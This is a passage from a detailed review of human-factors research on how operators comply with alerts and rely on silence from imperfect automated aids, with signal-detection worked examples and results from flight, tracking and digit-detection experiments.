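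In Schuler's meta-analysis, blind compliance rose with the PPV (regression slope 0.74), and blind reliance rose with the NPV (slope 0.89). Cross-checking fell as the predictive values rose, with slopes of −0.52 after alerts and −0.90 after silence. Counting only immediate actions would make an operator who checks every alert look the same as one who ignores every alert, although the first would catch the real events.

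In some experiments participants have to give up points to check. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) showed 72 students blurred images of nine digits for one second each and asked whether a 3 was present. After seeing the aid's "target" or "no target" cue, the students could decide at once or give up two points to see the image for another three seconds. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so a second look improved their expected score only if it raised their chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

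If a student often wants to check one kind of cue, that shows she is uncertain about it. If she doesn't check, it is unclear whether she is following every cue or trusting her own first impression. Wiczorek and Meyer therefore say that a complete analysis also needs the rates at which people directly comply and rely.

The final decision can also hide these differences, because a person who verifies a correct alarm and one who accepts it without checking it both act. *RelEYEance* (2025) describes a model that uses gaze patterns during verification to distinguish appropriate, excessive and insufficient acceptance of alarms suggested by an AI. In a second user study, the model reliably detected excessive and insufficient acceptance while people were still working, so a system could use it to remind them to check.

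### Comparing responses with an unaided baseline

Vashitz, Meyer and colleagues (2009), in *Defining and measuring physicians' responses to clinical reminders*, brought an explicit baseline into the definition of compliance. They studied a large reminder system for preventing further illness in patients with cardiovascular disease. As Boos and colleagues restate their definition, physicians comply if they are more likely to take a necessary action with the system than without it:

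P(action | necessary, with system) > P(action | necessary, without system)

If the inequality is reversed, the response is called *reactance*. In psychology, reactance means an urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat, but a lower rate of action does not prove that anyone felt this urge. Boos and her co-authors point out that people can disregard a cue without any negative feeling, and that only questioning them would reveal whether they had one.

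Vashitz and colleagues distinguished reliance from *spillover*, in which the physician takes a necessary action although no reminder has appeared. This might happen if reminders about some patients made the physician more alert to the same problem in others. The physicians showed compliance, probably because they found the reminders informative, but no reliance.

The inequality uses only cases in which the action was necessary, so a researcher cannot use it alone to distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to act. For example, a physician who began prescribing a drug to everyone would satisfy it. The researcher also needs to know how often people act when they should not.

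Wiczorek and colleagues took up the baseline and applied it to the criterion c, which uses both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Their scores are:

Compliance = c unaided − c after an alert

Reliance = c after silence − c unaided

The researcher calculates c separately after alerts and after silence, using the operator's hit and false alarm rates in each set of cases.

An operator who ignores the aid scores zero on both measures, no matter how skilled she is or how often she happens to agree with it. Positive scores mean that she shifts her criterion in the sensible direction, lowering it after an alert and raising it after silence. A negative compliance score would be the counterpart of reactance, since the alert would have made her less ready to act.

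### One operator worked through

Suppose an operator works first without an aid and then with the one described earlier, which has a d′ of 2 and no bias. Half of all cases are signals and both kinds of error are equally costly. Her results are:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| After an alert | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.50 |
| After silence | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.50 |

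Her compliance is 0 − (−0.50) = 0.50 and her reliance is 0.50 − 0 = 0.50, which means she uses both outputs to the same extent. Her d′ is the same in every row, so the aid has changed only her criterion.

A score of 0.50 is hard to interpret without knowing the optimal shift. This aid alerts to 84.1% of signals and 15.9% of noise, so an alert should lower the operator's ln β by ln(84.1/15.9), or 1.67. Because c is ln β divided by d′, and her d′ is 1, her c should also fall by 1.67 after an alert and rise by the same amount after silence. She has made only 30% of each adjustment. An operator with a higher d′ needs a smaller shift, and at a d′ of 3.3, a shift of 0.50 would be about right. Comparing raw scores can therefore mislead when groups differ in skill.

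Her joint hit rate with the aid is 0.841 × 0.84 + 0.159 × 0.50 = 0.786. The joint false alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.50 + 0.841 × 0.16 = 0.214. This gives a d′eff of about 1.59, well above her unaided 1 but below the aid's own 2. In 1,000 cases, she would make about 214 errors with the aid, 310 without it, and 159 if she always followed it.

She acts on 79% of alerts, almost the same share as the expert who never looked at the aid. The raw counts make the two operators look alike, although the expert's compliance score is zero.

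Adding the two scores gives c after silence minus c after an alert, in this case 1.0. The unaided criterion cancels out, so a researcher who wants only the total weight people give the aid does not need an unaided block. Douer and Meyer used this approach in their simulated factory. Students with a d′ of 1 who used the weaker aid set their two criteria 1.2 standard deviations apart, short of the ideal 1.6. This difference shows that people gave the aid too little weight, but not whether they did so after red lights, green lights or both.

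### Rare combinations of events

Calculating the scores requires the user's hit rate and false alarm rate after each output. Researchers can estimate the user's false alarm rate after an alert only from cases where the aid gave a false alarm, and the user's hit rate after silence only from cases where the aid missed a signal, and a good aid produces few of either.

The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues had blocks of 100 aided trials. The predictive values imply that the aid gave only four or five false alarms per block in the groups used to test compliance, and only four or five misses in the groups used to test reliance. With four such cases, a single response changes the estimated rate by 25 percentage points.

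Small numbers also produce rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the count and one case to the total, so that zero out of four becomes 0.5/5, or 10%, and four out of four becomes 90%. Suppose the operator in the worked example faces four false alarms and has a 50% chance of acting on each. Her true compliance score is 0.50. Even if her hit rate after an alert is exactly 84%, her estimated score will be −0.14 if she acts on none of the four and 1.14 if she acts on all of them. One of these two extremes will occur in one block out of eight.

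The correction can also create apparent sensitivity where there is none. If an operator obeys every alert in a block with 35 correct alerts and four false ones, her corrected hit rate is 98.6% and her corrected false alarm rate is 90%. These rates give a d′ of 0.9, as if she could tell correct alerts from false ones, and a compliance score that depends mostly on the number of trials. Wiczorek and her co-authors do not report how they handled rates of 0% or 100%. Averaging over the 15 students in each group reduces random error but does not remove such a bias.

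Realistic base rates make the problem much worse. In Kunar's first experiment, volunteers searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition for cancers that she had inserted into 10% of them. The computer aid marked 60 of the 100 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and left 20 unmarked. So even this long experiment gave only 20 cases per person in which a cancer was present and the aid was silent. At a base rate of 1%, each person would have to search 10,000 images to see 20 such cases.

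### Practice and a moving baseline

Operators usually improve during an experiment, so an early unaided block may not reflect how well they could later do alone. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore ran 40 unaided trials followed by 100 aided ones, twice, and compared each aided block with the unaided block just before it. In the groups whose aid had one predictive value of 75%, d′ was 0.98 unaided and 1.64 aided in the first pair of blocks, and 1.41 unaided and 1.46 aided in the second. The apparent benefit of the aid fell from 0.66 to 0.05, mainly because the students had become better at the task.

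Practice can also distort comparisons with a separate control group. In the flight simulation by Onnasch and colleagues, the unaided group improved most at detecting failures over three ten-minute blocks, so a comparison in the first block alone would have exaggerated the benefit of the aids. Douer and Meyer instead gave students 50 practice trials with each aid and analysed the 50 that followed.

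A change in the unaided criterion distorts the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose the operator in the worked example was too ready to see signals at first, with an unaided c of −0.3, but settled at 0 before getting the aid. A researcher who used the early baseline would calculate a compliance score of 0.20 and a reliance score of 0.80. The total would still be 1.0, but the operator would seem to trust silence far more than alerts.

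### Signal and noise curves of different widths

The formulas for d′ and c assume curves of equal width, but in many detection tasks signals vary more than noise. Suppose the signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the noise curve, and its centre lies one noise standard deviation to the right of the noise curve's centre. When unaided, an operator places her threshold midway between the two centres. She lowers it by half a noise standard deviation after an alert and raises it by the same amount after silence.

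The usual formula gives a d′ of 0.67 after an alert, 0.83 unaided and 1.00 after silence. Only her threshold has moved, but these values make it look as if alerts made her careless and silence made her more perceptive. Both of her scores are 0.42, but would be 0.50 with equal widths. Researchers can estimate the widths by asking operators how confident they are in each decision, which gives several pairs of hit and false alarm rates for each condition. This requires still more trials in the rare cells.

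### When the aid changes how carefully people look

Sometimes d′ does change, because an alert can prompt a closer look and an all-clear can end the search early. Kunar describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people miss rare targets for two separate reasons. They demand more evidence before reporting a target, which is a change of criterion, and they stop searching sooner, which leaves them with less evidence.

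Computer marks can affect the search in a similar way. In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people found more cancers when a mark was in the right place than when they searched without marks, but missed far more when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. The researchers concluded that people had come to depend on the marks instead of their own judgement.

A shorter search can look like a stricter criterion in the baseline-corrected scores. Suppose that after silence the operator in the worked example looks so briefly that her d′ falls from 1 to 0.5, while her threshold stays half a standard deviation above the centre of the noise curve. Her false alarm rate remains 31% and her hit rate falls to 50%. Both c and her reliance score are then 0.25, although she has not raised her threshold. She is still relying on the aid, because she checks less, but she needs to search for longer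 rather than accept weaker evidence. Reporting d′ separately after alerts and after silence would distinguish a shorter search from a stricter criterion, provided that the aid misses enough signals to estimate d′ after silence.

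## What false alarms and misses do to operators with several tasks

An operator can look at only one display at a time, so an aid's errors can harm work unrelated to the event it detects. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into a Multi-Task Situations*, explains how misses and false alarms redirect a pilot's attention.

When an aid misses some failures, the pilot checks the raw data more often while the aid is silent, to catch what it overlooks. These extra checks take time from flying and watching for other aircraft.

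False alarms change how operators respond to alerts. A pilot who has answered many false alarms tends to finish the current task before turning to the gauges, and then checks them carefully before acting. As a result, the pilot takes longer to respond to real failures and doesn't respond to some alerts at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

The effect of false alarms on the pilot's other work is harder to predict. Each alert the pilot answers interrupts another task, and the pilot loses time both checking the alert and resuming the task. Colcombe points out that interruptions harm some tasks more than others. A pilot who has marked the place in a checklist can carry on from there, but an aircraft may drift off course while nobody is steering, and a pilot who breaks off a mental calculation may have to start again. But a pilot who postpones or ignores alerts keeps them from interrupting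 other work.

### Simulated drone flights

Dixon and Wickens (2006) asked pilots to fly a simulated drone along a route, search the ground for targets and monitor four gauges with an auditory alert to help. The gauges had green and red zones, so pilots could tell at a glance whether a system had failed. According to Colcombe, pilots whose alert missed more failures did worse on their other tasks but caught more of the failures it missed. Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms responded more slowly to failures, particularly when they were busy.

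Later accounts disagree about what the false alarms did to reliance. Colcombe writes that they increased it, as if pilots assumed that an aid that alerted so readily would miss little. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, write that false alarms appeared to affect both compliance and reliance, but that the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to give strong evidence. The aids in these early studies also made few errors, typically two or three of the more common kind.

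The eye-tracking experiment by Wickens and colleagues used a similar simulation, with 39 student pilots in four groups. Two groups had a faulty aid. One group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures, and the other group's aid gave one false alarm and missed three. The experimenters told the pilots which kind of error to expect. In the table, "busy" means the failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target.

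| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on the gauges, routine flight | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Viewing time on the ground image, routine flight | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Ground targets found, routine flight | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
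| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures behaved as the attention account predicts. They turned to the gauges within four seconds of an alert, as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid. During routine flight they watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, and they found the fewest ground targets. The extra monitoring did not improve their detection of failures. Every group caught all the failures in routine flight, and this group overlooked failures only while inspecting a target.

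Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms took almost as long to look at the gauges as pilots who had heard no alert. When busy, they detected only 42% of failures, although the aid had signaled nearly all of them. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, so a pilot who put off looking could run out of time. Those who did respond took 23 seconds on average, about seven seconds longer than the average time to the first look. Pilots with the perfect aid responded almost as soon as they looked. Wickens and his co-authors attribute the extra seconds to checking whether the alert was true.

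That estimate is rough. Unaided pilots took 19 seconds on average to look at the gauges but only 11.5 seconds to respond, which is possible only if the two averages cover different sets of failures. The viewing shares are also somewhat uncertain, since those for the simulation's four displays add up to between 104% and 111%.

The evidence that false alarms slowed responses was stronger than the evidence that misses harmed other work. The differences between groups in first looks and in detecting failures when busy were highly significant, but the difference in targets found was only marginal (p = 0.10). Contrary to the simple account, the pilots who mostly got false alarms watched the gauges about as much as unaided pilots, so the aid saved them almost no monitoring, even though it rarely missed a failure.

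### A tracking task and a gauge that is hard to read

Dixon and colleagues designed their experiment to measure such effects more precisely. They replaced the search for occasional targets with a continuous tracking task, in which any lapse of attention shows up as tracking error, and had the aid make 32 errors per person instead of a few.

The participants were 32 students in four groups of eight. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target in the upper part of the screen. A gauge in the lower part showed thousands with a yellow bar and hundreds with a moving needle. Two numbers above the gauge gave the ideal value and the permitted deviation, for example 5,500 and 800. If the reading left that range, the system had failed and the student had to press a key. Both numbers changed every 30 seconds, when a new trial began, so checking the gauge took mental arithmetic. The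 experimenters told the students to give the two tasks equal priority and paid bonuses for performance.

After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials, of which half contained a failure. Failures and false alarms always began between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial. A synthesised voice gave the alert. At the end of each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student's response had been correct. One group had no aid, and the others had these:

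| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| False-alarm-prone | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 56% | 100% |
| Miss-prone | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 56% |

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error theirs would make. An ideal operator would act on every alert from the miss-prone aid without checking. With the false-alarm-prone aid, the operator would check the gauge after an alert but would not need to search for failures while the aid was silent.

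### Responses to the alerts

The students with the miss-prone aid treated its alerts as certain. They acted on every one, in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. The aid's 32 misses had no detectable effect on their compliance.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time after a true alert | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
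| Detection of failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Acted on correct alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Acted on false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Did not act when silence was correct | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Did not act when the aid missed a failure | – | – | – | 5% |

With the false-alarm-prone aid, students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, about four times as long as students with the perfect aid and longer than students with no aid. Their sensitivity to failures (d′) was also about a third lower than that of the unaided students. They would have detected failures better if they had been able to ignore the aid.

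Dixon and colleagues think the students responded slowly because they checked the gauge before agreeing with an alert. They also cite the students' acting on only 35% of false alarms as evidence of low compliance. But 35% is high for people who could read the gauge. Unaided students had a d′ of 3.03, so if they had no bias, they reported a failure in only about 6.5% of trials without one. The aided students acted on 93% of correct alerts and 35% of false alarms, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.5 after an alert. Even after checking, then, they discriminated worse than unaided students and leaned toward reporting a failure. An alert from this aid should hardly have moved an ideal operator's criterion, because the aid alerted in 80% of trials without a failure as well as in every trial with one. The students' final decisions therefore indicate too much compliance, although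 their response times indicate too little.

Students using the miss-prone aid had to find most failures themselves. They caught 95% of those it missed, and their overall d′ did not differ reliably from that of the unaided group. But when the aid was correctly silent, they falsely reported a failure 18% of the time, compared with 7% for students using the perfect aid.

### Tracking during silence

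Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only from the start of each trial until a failure or false alarm began. The aid was silent during this period, and at least 18 seconds had passed since any alert in the previous trial. Poor tracking therefore suggested that the student was watching the gauge, since it could not be the immediate result of answering an alert.

Mean tracking error was 182 with the miss-prone aid and 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, but this difference was not statistically reliable (p > 0.10). Taken together, the two faulty aids led to reliably worse tracking than no aid.

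The authors seem to have swapped the mean tracking errors for the other two groups. The technical report gives 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but states in the same sentence that the perfect aid may have improved tracking, which would mean a lower error. The p-value of 0.07 supports this reading. It matches a one-sided test for an improvement, which would have given a value above 0.9 if the perfect aid had made tracking worse. In either order, both means are well below those of the groups with faulty aids.

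Worse tracking makes sense for the students with the miss-prone aid, since they could catch the failures it missed only by watching the gauge. The false-alarm-prone aid announced every failure, so watching the gauge while it was silent could at most prepare students to judge the next alert. Yet the students with this aid also tracked worse than those with the perfect aid, whose silence was just as trustworthy. The same difference appeared when the researchers analysed only trials with no failure and no alert, although each student with the false-alarm-prone aid had only eight of these.

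False alarms therefore harmed both tasks in this experiment, while misses mainly harmed tracking. It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded one student from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking, which left seven. The faulty aids either gave an alert in 80% of the periods when nothing was wrong or missed 80% of failures, and few real aids would err that often. Each faulty aid also made only one kind of error, whereas changing an aid's threshold reduces one kind and increases the other.

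### Cockpit alerts for nearby aircraft

Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do two tasks at once in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle, a stand-in for flying the aircraft, while a smaller display in the corner of the screen showed nearby traffic. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and the pilots had to click on any that would come within three nautical miles of their own. An aid warned of these conflicts by turning the border of the traffic display red or by repeating the word "conflict" aloud. In half of the sessions, it also gave an intermediate alert for borderline cases.

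Twelve pilots took part in the first experiment, where the yes-or-no version of the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. Another twelve took part in the second, where the aid had a lower alert threshold. According to Colcombe's dissertation on the same experiments, it then made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The PPV fell from 78% to 69%, and the NPV rose from 71% to 86%. The aid's d′ was similar in both experiments, at 1.33 and 1.54.

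This time pilots performed better on both tasks with the aid that gave more false alarms. Mean tracking error was 245, compared with 274 in the first experiment, as one would expect if pilots spent less time checking for missed conflicts. (According to the dissertation's abstract, tracking error rose with the false alarm rate, but according to its results section and the journal article, it fell.) The pilots' d′ for conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89. Responses were not slower overall, but they were about a second slower when the tracking task was easy or the aid used three levels of alert.

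The improvement in tracking is consistent with the findings of Dixon and colleagues. They compared a false-alarm-prone aid with a perfect one, so its 32 extra false alarms brought no reduction in misses, and tracking suffered. In the cockpit study, six more false alarms came with six fewer misses, so silence became more trustworthy.

The rise in the pilots' d′ is harder to explain. The aid was only slightly better in the second experiment. Even pilots who used it perfectly would have needed their own d′ to be about 3.2 to reach 3.38, compared with 1.6 to reach the first experiment's 1.89, according to Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best joint performance. They must therefore have judged the traffic much better themselves. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots waited longer before deciding, by which time the paths of the aircraft were clearer, but concede that much of the gain remains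 unexplained. A delay of a second in some conditions seems too small to explain it. The two experiments also used different pilots. Wickens and Colcombe found no difference between the groups in experience, but they did not assign pilots to the two thresholds at random.

A further analysis went against the prediction that false alarms reduce compliance. Wickens and Colcombe compared how quickly pilots responded to conflicts that the aid announced and to conflicts that it missed. With yes-or-no alerts, pilots responded more slowly to announced conflicts than to missed ones in the first experiment, but faster in the second. By this measure, compliance was higher in the second experiment, where the aid gave more false alarms. The measure is imperfect because it is based on the time since an aircraft appeared on the screen, not the time since the alert.

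Colcombe describes a similarly surprising result from an experiment by Bustamante, Anderson and Bliss (2004), in which participants monitored a system while doing a tracking task. When tracking was difficult, an aid with a low or medium threshold sped up their responses to problems, but an aid with a high threshold, which gave fewer false alarms, did not. This may be because a high-threshold aid signals fewer of the problems, so people have to find more of them unaided.

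The form of the alert also affected the pilots' other work. In the first cockpit experiment, pilots detected conflicts better with the voice than with the red border (a d′ of 2.14 against 1.37) and tracked equally well with both. In the second, detection was almost the same, but tracking error was slightly higher with the voice (250 against 239, p < 0.10). Wickens and Colcombe conclude that sounds distract more from other tasks when alerts are frequent. The evidence for this is thin, because alerts were only slightly more frequent in the second experiment. By Colcombe's counts, the yes-or-no aid gave 52 alerts per 80 aircraft, compared with 46 in the first.

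About half of the aircraft in both experiments were on a conflicting path, far more than a pilot would meet in real airspace. Wickens and Colcombe therefore warn against assuming that a low threshold would help as much where conflicts are rare and most alerts are false.

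## Whether compliance and reliance are independent

People can respond to alerts and to silence differently, and a single quantity called trust cannot explain all the results. It is less certain that the two responses are fully independent. In several experiments, false alarms also made people less willing to rely on silence, but larger experiments found no such effect overall. There is little evidence that misses weaken compliance.

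### Three hypotheses

Wiczorek and colleagues set out three possibilities. Compliance and reliance may be separate responses, each based on how often the relevant message is right. They may both depend on a single level of trust in the aid, so that any error weakens both. Or false alarms may weaken both responses while misses weaken only reliance.

The hypotheses make different predictions for an experiment that lowers one predictive value and keeps the other constant:

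| | Only the PPV falls | Only the NPV falls |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate responses | Compliance falls | Reliance falls |
| One underlying trust | Both fall | Both fall |
| Asymmetric link | Both fall | Reliance falls |

If the other value changed too, some crossover would be rational.

### What a single dissociation can show

Psychologists call it a dissociation when a change affects one response but not another. Onnasch and colleagues found one in their flight simulation, where the aids missed failures but never gave false alarms. As the session went on, students whose aid missed the most failures looked at the gauges more during silence, while every group with an aid looked at them less during alerts. The misses seemed to weaken reliance without weakening compliance.

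A single level of trust could produce the same pattern. Suppose an operator's trust runs from 0 to 100. She acts on every alert when it is above 50, and she checks during silence unless it is above 80. If misses lower her trust from 90 to 65, she will start checking during silence but still act on every alert. Only her reliance changes, although the same trust controls both responses.

If compliance and reliance both rose with a single quantity, such as trust, the aid that people trusted more would produce at least as much of each. To rule this out, researchers need two aids, one that people comply with more and another that they rely on more. Wickens and his colleagues found this pattern in a drone simulation. Pilots responded faster to alerts from an aid that mostly missed failures than to alerts from one that mostly gave false alarms, but they also watched the gauges more when the first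 aid was silent. They therefore complied more with the first aid and relied on it less.

State-trace analysis extends this test to many conditions. The researcher plots each condition as a point, with compliance on one axis and reliance on the other. If one quantity drives both responses, all the points must lie, apart from random error, on a single curve that never turns downward. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation*, used this method with people who searched aerial photographs for enemy targets. An aid gave a recommendation for each photograph, and Rice varied the aid's reliability and the kind of error it made. Only a theory with more than one process could explain the results. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four models in a similar task, found the same result,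 and called the evidence conclusive.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single underlying trust fully explains both behaviors. But the second process may not be a second kind of trust, because an operator who had simply learned how often the alerts were right and how often the silences were right would also produce points that no single curve could fit. State-trace analysis also cannot distinguish separate responses from an asymmetric link, because both hypotheses involve more than one quantity.

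### Aids that make one kind of error

Early support for an asymmetric link came from experiments with aids that made only false alarms or only misses, such as the tracking experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. The asymmetry arose possibly because false alarms are easier to notice. An operator who checks the gauges after a false alarm discovers the error at once, but may never learn of a miss.

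Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, made the two kinds of error equally conspicuous. The aid gave its judgement as a text message at the start of each trial, and another message at the end told participants whether they had been right. Participants still used an aid that gave false alarms less than an equally reliable aid that missed targets, and they performed worse with it. The difference shrank in a second experiment when the false alarms were worded as neutral messages instead of explicit wrong judgements, so wording alone can apparently change how strongly people react to an aid's false alarms.

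A later attempt to replicate the effect mostly failed. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) had people screen simulated baggage, either alone or with an aid prone to misses or to false alarms. A points scheme encouraged participants to be cautious, willing or neutral about reporting a target. The researchers suspected that people might simply prefer an aid whose bias matched their own, but found no such preference. When a target was present, participants responded faster with the miss-prone aid, but false alarms and misses showed no general difference in their effects on response times or accuracy.

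The one difference they found is compatible with compliance and reliance being separate responses. A miss-prone aid's alerts are more likely to be right, so people have good reason to accept them quickly.

### Varying the two predictive values separately

Wiczorek and her colleagues tested whether the asymmetry would remain when aids made both kinds of error. Sixty students judged whether a blurred grid of nine digits contained a 3, answering "threat" or "no threat". A red or green cue appeared two seconds before each image. After each answer, the students rated their confidence and then learned whether they had answered correctly.

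Each of the four groups of 15 students used a different aid. The researchers measured compliance and reliance by how far the students' criterion shifted from an unaided block. The error counts below follow from the predictive values, since half of the images contained a 3.

| PPV | NPV | False alarms per 100 trials | Misses per 100 trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 4 | 15 | Students complied |
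| 90% | 95% | 5 | 2 | Students complied to a similar extent |
| 75% | 90% | 15 | 4 | No reliance |
| 95% | 90% | 2 | 5 | Students relied on green cues |

The NPV did not significantly affect compliance, but the PPV clearly affected reliance (p = 0.004). The effect was similar in both aided blocks, so it must have appeared early and did not fade with practice.

The green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups used to test reliance, so an ideal operator would have raised ln β by 2.2 after a green cue with either aid. An unbiased student with a d′ of 1, about what the students achieved at first without help, would be right after 90% of the green cues if she accepted them all, but after only 69% if she ignored them.

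Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, report the same asymmetry in response times. But the PPV had no significant effect on the measure of reliance based on the students' confidence ratings. The students may have given less weight to the green cues without feeling less sure of their answers.

The evidence for an asymmetry is weaker than the p-value suggests. Finding that one effect is significant and the other is not doesn't show that the two differ, and the 2012 paper does not compare them directly. The experiment also had so few false alarms per block that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the NPV on compliance.

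A single underlying level of trust could even explain the result. The 2012 paper compares compliance only between the two groups with different NPVs, so it does not show whether compliance fell when the PPV did. If compliance is more robust than reliance, an aid that errs often could lower trust enough to end reliance without affecting compliance. A stronger test would combine high and low PPVs with high and low NPVs and measure both responses in every group.

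### Why false alarms might weaken reliance

The digit experiment makes it unlikely that the asymmetry arises only because false alarms are easier to see. A coloured cue appeared on every aided trial, and the students got feedback on each one, so a miss was as visible as a false alarm. Wiczorek and her colleagues allow that people might still pay closer attention when a cue signals a threat, which would make errors on those trials more vivid. The effect of wording in Rice and McCarley's second experiment fits this idea.

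How easily people notice a miss may also affect how much it damages trust. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites work by Madhavan and colleagues (2006) in which misses and false alarms on easy cases did similar damage to trust. A person who sees the aid miss something obvious may judge it as harshly as one who has responded to a needless alert.

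Interruption is another possible cause, because an operator who repeatedly stops other work for nothing may lose patience with the whole system. This could add to the effect in a cockpit, but it cannot explain the effect in the digit experiment, where students had only one task and a red or green cue came before every image.

Wiczorek and her colleagues also suggest that people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. This would make reliance easy to lose, because accepting a wrong all-clear leads to a miss. They cite Gérard and Manzey (2010), who found that a few misses reduced reliance disproportionately, whereas the PPV had to fall further before compliance declined.

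*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) found similar caution among students who could check the raw data. The students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. An aid gave each container a red or green light, and checking the container's true state interrupted the arithmetic for about eight seconds. In the second of four experiments, students whose aid had an NPV of 98% checked almost none of the green-lit containers, while those whose aid had an NPV of 93% checked about 40% of them.

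That was far more checking than the points scheme justified. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so checking a green light with a 7% chance of being wrong gained 0.28 points on average. At the speed the students worked, eight seconds of arithmetic earned about one point. But a heavier workload could reduce checking. When Manzey and colleagues added a third task in another experiment, students whose aid had the same NPV of 93% checked only about 9% of green lights.

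### Risk and rechecking

If fear of misses makes reliance fragile, a more dangerous setting should make the asymmetry stronger. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in their digit task, in which students could take a second look. They told half of the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and showed them red and green cues. They told the others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, and showed them dark and light blue cues. The points were the same in both versions.

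Within each version, students used one of three aids. The neutral aid had a positive predictive value (PPV) and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 80%. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%, and the miss-prone aid had a PPV of 80% and an NPV of 60%. An ideal operator would trust "no target" cues from the neutral and false-alarm-prone aids equally.

The risky description increased rechecking mainly among students with the false-alarm-prone aid. They often rechecked both kinds of cue in the cancer version, as an asymmetric link predicts, but rechecked much less in the tissue version. Students also rechecked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, even with the neutral aid.

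Wiczorek and Meyer take this as support for fear of misses, but warn that the results should be interpreted cautiously. The three aids did not differ significantly in which kind of cue students rechecked, so the asymmetry within the cancer version is based only on the pattern of averages. A simpler explanation for the extra checks after "no target" cues is that a student who has seen a 3 knows the answer, while one who hasn't seen it in a one-second glance may have overlooked it. This would also explain why students in the tissue version tended to recheck the cues that meant "no 3".

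Wiczorek and Meyer recommend that future tests use a neutral aid with predictive values of at least 95%. People may regard a negative predictive value of 80% as too low whatever the positive predictive value is, which would make it hard to distinguish a general sensitivity to misses from an effect of false alarms.

### One impression of the whole system

Fear of misses explains why people give up reliance easily, but not why false alarms would weaken reliance when the all-clear remains just as accurate. That would happen only if false alarms lowered operators' opinion of the aid as a whole.

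People do generalise in this way, even from one device to another. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) asked participants to monitor eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids never erred. The eighth was 70% reliable and made either false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error made participants depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance more than misses did. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) call this spread of mistrust contagion in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*.

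Some generalisation is sensible when experience is limited. Someone who knows little about seven aids may reasonably learn something from the failures of an eighth that looks the same. The same applies within one aid, because misses are rare and an operator may have few chances to learn how accurate its silence is. In the digit experiment, the aid with a PPV of 75% gave about 38 green cues per block, of which four were wrong. Its 15 false alarms gave more evidence that the aid made errors, but that evidence concerned the accuracy of its alarms, not of its green cues.

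Most of the results fit if operators combine a general impression of the aid with some knowledge of how accurate each message is, and if they give up reliance sooner than compliance. A general impression alone cannot explain why pilots complied more with one faulty aid and relied more on the other.

Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton propose a cruder explanation, that participants in their experiment seemed to attend only to how often the alarm sounded, regardless of how the automation behaved. The researchers attribute this to a simple reward structure with no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. Alarm rate alone does not explain the digit experiment well. The aid with a PPV of 75% gave red cues in 62% of trials although only half of the images contained a 3, and students who noticed that it gave too many alerts should have found its green cues more believable.

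### Experiments that found no crossover

The chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with 256 students in all, provide the largest body of evidence against an effect of false alarms on reliance. The aid always had a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied the base rate of faulty containers, which produced positive predictive values from 10% to 90% and negative predictive values from 98% down to 41%.

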